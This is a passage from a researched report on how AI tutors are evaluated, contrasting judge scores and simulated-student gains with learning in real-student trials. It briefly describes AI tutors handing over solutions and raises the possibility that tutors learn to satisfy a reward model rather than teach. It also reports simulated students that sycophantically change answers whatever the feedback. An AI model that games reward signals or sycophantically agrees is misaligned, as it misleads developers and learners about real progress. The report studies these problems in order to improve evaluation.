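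The two figures are compatible. Qwen3-14B averaged about six messages per dialogue. If each message had an independent 46% chance of giving away the solution, about 98% of dialogues would give it away at some point, even though more than half of all messages would not. The comparison shows that a tutor can do well on single replies and still give away nearly every solution before the lesson ends. It doesn't show that Ped-RM rewards giving away solutions, because nobody scored the same dialogues both ways.

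Conversely, EDUARDO's training cut this model's handover rate from 98% to 32%, but its MathDial win rate rose only from 70% to 71%. A developer who relied on that win rate would have concluded that the training had almost no effect.

### What a simulated student can measure

The gain on the new problem barely separates one tutor from another, though it should be a better guide than Ped-RM. Every competent tutor in the study, including models with no EDUARDO training, produced a gain between 0.19 and 0.29. Macina and colleagues call the measure a weak instrument for ranking tutors and base their claims about teaching quality on Ped-RM and other judges. The evidence that EDUARDO works therefore still depends on judges' opinions, even though the method rewards students' results.

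The student "learns" only what it writes in its notes, because its underlying model never changes. People remember some of what a tutor tells them, though usually less than what they work out themselves. The tutor's words are hidden from the student during the test, so a clear explanation that it understood but didn't write down doesn't help it. The test also comes immediately after the lesson, so it can't measure forgetting.

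EDUARDO does avoid one known problem with simulated students. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a "competence paradox", in which a capable model told to play a weak student falls back on its own knowledge. Macina and colleagues' student gets problems wrong because it can't solve them, not because it was told to act confused or given a misconception to perform.

Even so, the student's answer may not depend much on whether the tutor's diagnosis is right. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested how seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, respond to three kinds of feedback when playing a student who has given a wrong answer. On arithmetic problems, Llama switched to the correct answer 73% of the time when the feedback addressed the misconception behind the wrong answer, 68% when it addressed a different misconception, and 59% when it said only that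 the answer was wrong.

To summarise such results, Do and colleagues subtract the average rate for the two unhelpful kinds of feedback from the rate for the helpful kind:

selectivity = 0.73 − (0.68 + 0.59) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.09

A student that changed its answer only when the feedback addressed its misconception could score up to 1. The stronger models scored close to zero because they corrected themselves more than 90% of the time, whatever feedback they received. If EDUARDO's student behaves similarly, a tutor loses very little by misdiagnosing a mistake. It may not, because Do and colleagues assigned the wrong answers, while EDUARDO's student makes its own mistakes and may find them harder to correct. Fine-tuning on examples of selective responses raised Llama's selectivity by about 0.45 on the arithmetic problems but only 0.09 on a set with more finely distinguished misconceptions. Do and colleagues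 didn't train a tutor with the improved student.

Simulated students also make different mistakes from real ones. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models write the pupil's next message in chats between human tutors and middle-school pupils on Eedi. When the real pupil made an error, GPT-4.1, using a student prompt adapted from TutorRL's, made the same one about 2% of the time by an automated count and 4% by human ratings. More often, it gave a correct answer. Low figures are expected because nobody can predict exactly what a child will get wrong, but smaller models fine-tuned on real chats did better, at 5 to 8% by the automated count.

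A tutor that trains with such a student gets little practice with the mistakes real pupils make. A pupil who adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5 has a mistaken idea about fractions that may survive several good explanations. Llama-3.1-8B probably gets that sum right, and its failures on harder problems may have different causes.

In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) list five recurring hazards of simulated students, including fake confusion, leaked answers and unrealistic patterns of learning. EDUARDO's design addresses the first two fairly well, but it can't rule out the third without real learners. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 14 used simulated students and 10 measured learning in people. Only one tested whether people could transfer what they had learned or retain it over time. Many of the others weren't designed to measure learning,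 but EDUARDO's central claim is about learning, and its tutors have so far taught only other language models.

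## What real students learn compared with how tutors are rated

EDUARDO has taught only simulated students, but other AI tutors have taught thousands of real ones, in studies that ended with a test, an exam or a course grade. Most of these studies compare having an AI tutor with not having one. They don't examine how developers trained the tutors, so a poor result isn't evidence of reward hacking.

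### One researcher, two results

In October 2026, Jing Liu, who directs an education data centre at the University of Maryland, released two studies with contrasting results. Barshay (2026) describes both in *Same researcher, opposite results*, written for the Hechinger Report, an American education news site.

The first study followed 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, who had access to Goblins during the 2025–26 school year. Goblins is a maths practice site whose AI tutor gives step-by-step help by text, by voice and on a virtual whiteboard. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end maths test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, equates it to about three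 extra months of learning.

This study was observational, so the pupils who solved more problems may have learned more because they were more motivated. Teachers also decided which pupils got problems, and those who assigned them regularly may have taught differently in other ways. Two problems a week is a little over 50 in a school year. Three months of learning would be a lot to gain from so few problems, which makes it more likely that something besides the tutor contributed.

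The usage figures are firmer. Half of the pupils reached two problems a week, while the rule of thumb in education technology is that about 5% of students use a product as its makers recommend. But only 6% of the Goblins pupils met the more common standard of half an hour a week. Liu suspects that pupils liked being able to talk aloud to a cartoon avatar of their own teacher.

The second study was a randomised trial, and its results were worse. The University of Maryland had built a Virtual Study Assistant, a chatbot that answers questions from an instructor's own course materials, and the provost wanted evidence before offering it to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their classes, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it. (A conference listing, EDUCAUSE's *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*, gives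 larger numbers, with over 40 instructors and 3,000 students.)

According to the University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, students with access to a chatbot got lower final grades and participated much less on the course website. The estimated effects were larger for first-generation students, whose parents did not complete university. The university concludes that giving students a chatbot is not teaching in itself, and that using one may displace activities such as solving problems, going to office hours and working with other students.

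The drop also appeared among students who had access to the assistant but never used it, which displacement doesn't easily explain. The assistant can't have given those students a bad explanation or done their work for them. Perhaps professors who had the assistant ran their courses differently, or students who used it were less active on the course website, which left less there for everyone else. Chance could also play a part, because with 15 professors on each side, a few strict graders can shift the average. The trial is reasonable evidence against simply adding this assistant to a course, but it provides little evidence about the quality of the assistant's replies.

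### The gain depends on the comparison

Other randomised trials have found that students learned more with an AI tutor, but the size of the gain depends on what the comparison group did instead.

The gain from an AI tutor is fairly large when the alternative is a textbook. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good performance. Access to an AI tutor raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Some students had to read on their own before they could use the tutor, and they did worse than those who could use it throughout, which surprised the researchers. This is evidence against the idea that delaying help is always good for learning, although the study restricted only when students could use the tutor, not what it could tell them.

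The gain is smaller when the comparison is with similar practice without AI. *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils used it during their daily remedial maths sessions, with the tutor set to coach them instead of giving answers. Their maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. But Khan Academy practice without AI produces similar gains, and the pupils rarely used the tutor, so most of the benefit probably came from the practice. Even if a judge had given every Khanmigo reply full marks, those ratings would not have shown how rarely pupils used it.

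*Making AI Tutoring Productive* separates the effect of the tutor from that of the practice more directly. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County used NUMI, a maths practice platform, either with or without its AI tutor. The researchers also randomised whether pupils had to master one stage before moving to the next. Pupils with the tutor progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they got more of those questions right. This accuracy is hard to interpret because it counts only the questions that each pupil reached. On a test a week later, pupils with the tutor showed marginal gains where it was part of mastery practice. Time spent talking to a tutor also leaves less time for the next problem, which judges don't measure when they score only the conversation.

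Comparisons with human teaching have had mixed results. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), college students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from a class built around active participation, a tougher comparison than a lecture. In the British classroom trial of Google's LearnLM, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 165 secondary pupils chatted with either human tutors or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. Pupils in the LearnLM group solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% of those given to pupils with human tutors alone.

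In that trial, a tutor checked every message and could rewrite it. The results therefore reflect a person and a model working together, and don't show how the pupils would have done with the unedited drafts. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, the registration of a larger follow-up, reports that tutors approved 76% of the drafts without substantive edits. The other 24% would be about 870 drafts, but tutors flagged factual errors in only five. They must have made nearly all their changes for other reasons, such as adjusting how much help a message gave, and a fact check alone would have missed those problems.

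A University of Cambridge trial, reported in *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025), favoured the teachers. Students aged 16 to 18 at one English college worked on difficult maths questions in two 20-minute rounds, with support from a teacher, a simplified version of the AI tutor Khanmigo, or the internet. They could attempt as many questions as they liked and use their support however they chose. The teachers and the AI tutor both gave hints rather than answers.

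According to a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), the students with a teacher solved the most questions, but those with the AI tutor rated their own effort significantly higher after the second round. Afterwards, 19.2% of the AI group felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of the teacher group and 32% of the internet group. With 154 questionnaires in all, those percentages would be about 10, 3 and 16 students, so the difference between the AI and teacher groups is roughly seven people. The lead researcher thinks the AI tutor helps students persist, while teachers are better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting to it. The students had support while they worked, so the number of questions they solved doesn't show what they could do alone later.

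Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (December 2026) describes a similar result from another Cambridge study, in which maths teaching with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), apparently about the same study, adds that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. Weak feedback would fit the results of KMP-Bench, where false statements made up only a small share of a model's losing replies. The Cambridge researchers also call the evidence base for AI tutors "lacking", at a time when the British government plans to offer them to disadvantaged pupils.

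Adak and colleagues, whose review covers work up to August 2026, conclude that language-model tutors can improve learning, depending on how the teaching is structured, whether learners engage with it, and how researchers measure learning. The trials above are consistent with this. Khanmigo's pupils seldom engaged with the tutor, NUMI's pupils gained when it was combined with mastery practice, and the British pupils had an expert correcting the tutor's choices. Adak and colleagues also stress that a tutor can keep to a Socratic style or a limit on help without its students benefiting. In a five-month high-school trial they describe, students did better on an unaided final exam when software adapted the order of the practice problems, an improvement that rating a tutor's wording would not detect.

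### Why following an explanation feels like learning

Developers could ask students whether a tutor helped, but students can follow an explanation without being able to solve the next problem on their own. Suppose the student who wrote 2/5 reads Reply D, the full solution, and honestly says that every line makes sense. On a test, the student would have to work out the steps for two new fractions without a solution to follow. A clearer explanation will tend to earn a higher rating, even if the student can do no more afterwards than before. Reply A, which asks two pointed questions, might leave the same student feeling less certain, because the questions expose what they don't yet know.

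Christian Rojas taught two consecutive classes of an economics course at UMass Amherst with the same lectures, assignments and exams. One class of 29 students could use tools such as ChatGPT, received guidance on how to use them, and had to disclose their use. The other class, of 28, could not use AI and got advice on studying without it. Rojas reports in *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* that the AI class felt more confident, efficient and engaged, and scored better on in-class quizzes and activities, but did no better on supervised exams or final grades.

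The extra confidence may still have been justified. Two groups of this size would reliably reveal only a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations or more, over three times the gain in the textbook comparison, and Rojas acknowledges that the sample may have been too small. The students were also not assigned individually, so the morning class may have differed from the later one from the start. The course does show that students' reports can improve clearly while any gain in learning is too small to detect. Adak and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a scripted tutor engaged students more than reading did but gave them no significant short-term advantage in learning.

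The opposite can happen as well. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain in learning but no detectable rise in satisfaction or engagement:

| | Estimated effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | −0.11 | −0.31 to 0.10 |
| Engagement | −0.07 | −0.35 to 0.20 |

Both intervals include zero, so students may have been slightly more satisfied or slightly less. The measures are also crude. Satisfaction came from end-of-term ratings of the course or instructor, not the AI, and engagement meant attendance in some classes and homework or time online in others. Even so, a university judging the tool by its course evaluations would have found no reason to keep it.

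These findings don't show that students dislike good teaching, and in the Maryland trial participation and grades fell together. But ratings don't always change in line with learning, so a developer who has only the ratings can't tell whether they did. Medical students rated the ward-round tutor ClinTutor-R1 highly but weren't tested, and the statistics learners who overlooked their chatbot's planted errors had no reason to rate it lower for them.

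### Do judges' scores predict learning?

To test directly whether higher-rated tutors teach better, researchers would have a judge score several tutors, let comparable groups of students learn from each one, and check whether the tutors with higher scores also produced larger learning gains. Such comparisons are hard to assemble because few studies measure learning in people. Of the 88 studies in Adak and colleagues' review, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, 34 recorded some later outcome for the learner or the task, and only 10 measured learning in people.

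The Dutch high-school trial of teaching prompts came close to testing whether the prompts its judge scored highest also taught students more, but too few students did the exercises to tell.

*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course, each with feedback from one of two AI tutors, and checked whether students acted on the feedback and applied it correctly. The tutors differed substantially on these measures in ways that ratings of their teaching quality did not capture. How helpful students found the feedback was also more closely associated with what they did with it than with teaching quality alone.

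So students' opinions carry some information, at least about whether feedback was usable. But the two tutors served different semesters, so some of the difference may come from the students. Students can also apply feedback correctly without learning from it, for example by pasting in a corrected line.

Khan Academy collects both kinds of evidence for Khanmigo. An automated assessment rates a pupil's engagement in each exchange as passive, active or constructive. A separate measure records whether the pupil answers the next problem on the same skill without help. If versions of Khanmigo that score higher on the first measure also do better on the second, that would support using such ratings in training. However, the second measure is taken in the same session, so it can't distinguish a pupil who has learned a method from one who only remembers the last example.

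A full comparison would be expensive because the differences between tutors are probably small. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two tutors, at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is:

students per tutor = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²

The trial needs about 1,570 students per tutor to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two tutors, which is more than Khanmigo gained in a year. Comparing only two tutors would also be a weak test of the judge, because a judge that guessed would pick the better one half the time. Five tutors would be a fairer test but would require nearly 8,000 students, and more if the researchers had to randomise whole classes.

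A cheaper study would take a single tutor and check whether the students whose conversations scored highest also did best on a later test. But the judge's scores would predict the test results even if the tutor had taught nobody anything, because able students do better on tests and also give thoughtful answers, which give the tutor something to build on and make the whole conversation look better. Testing the students beforehand would remove some of this effect, but randomly assigning them to tutors with high and low scores would be more convincing.
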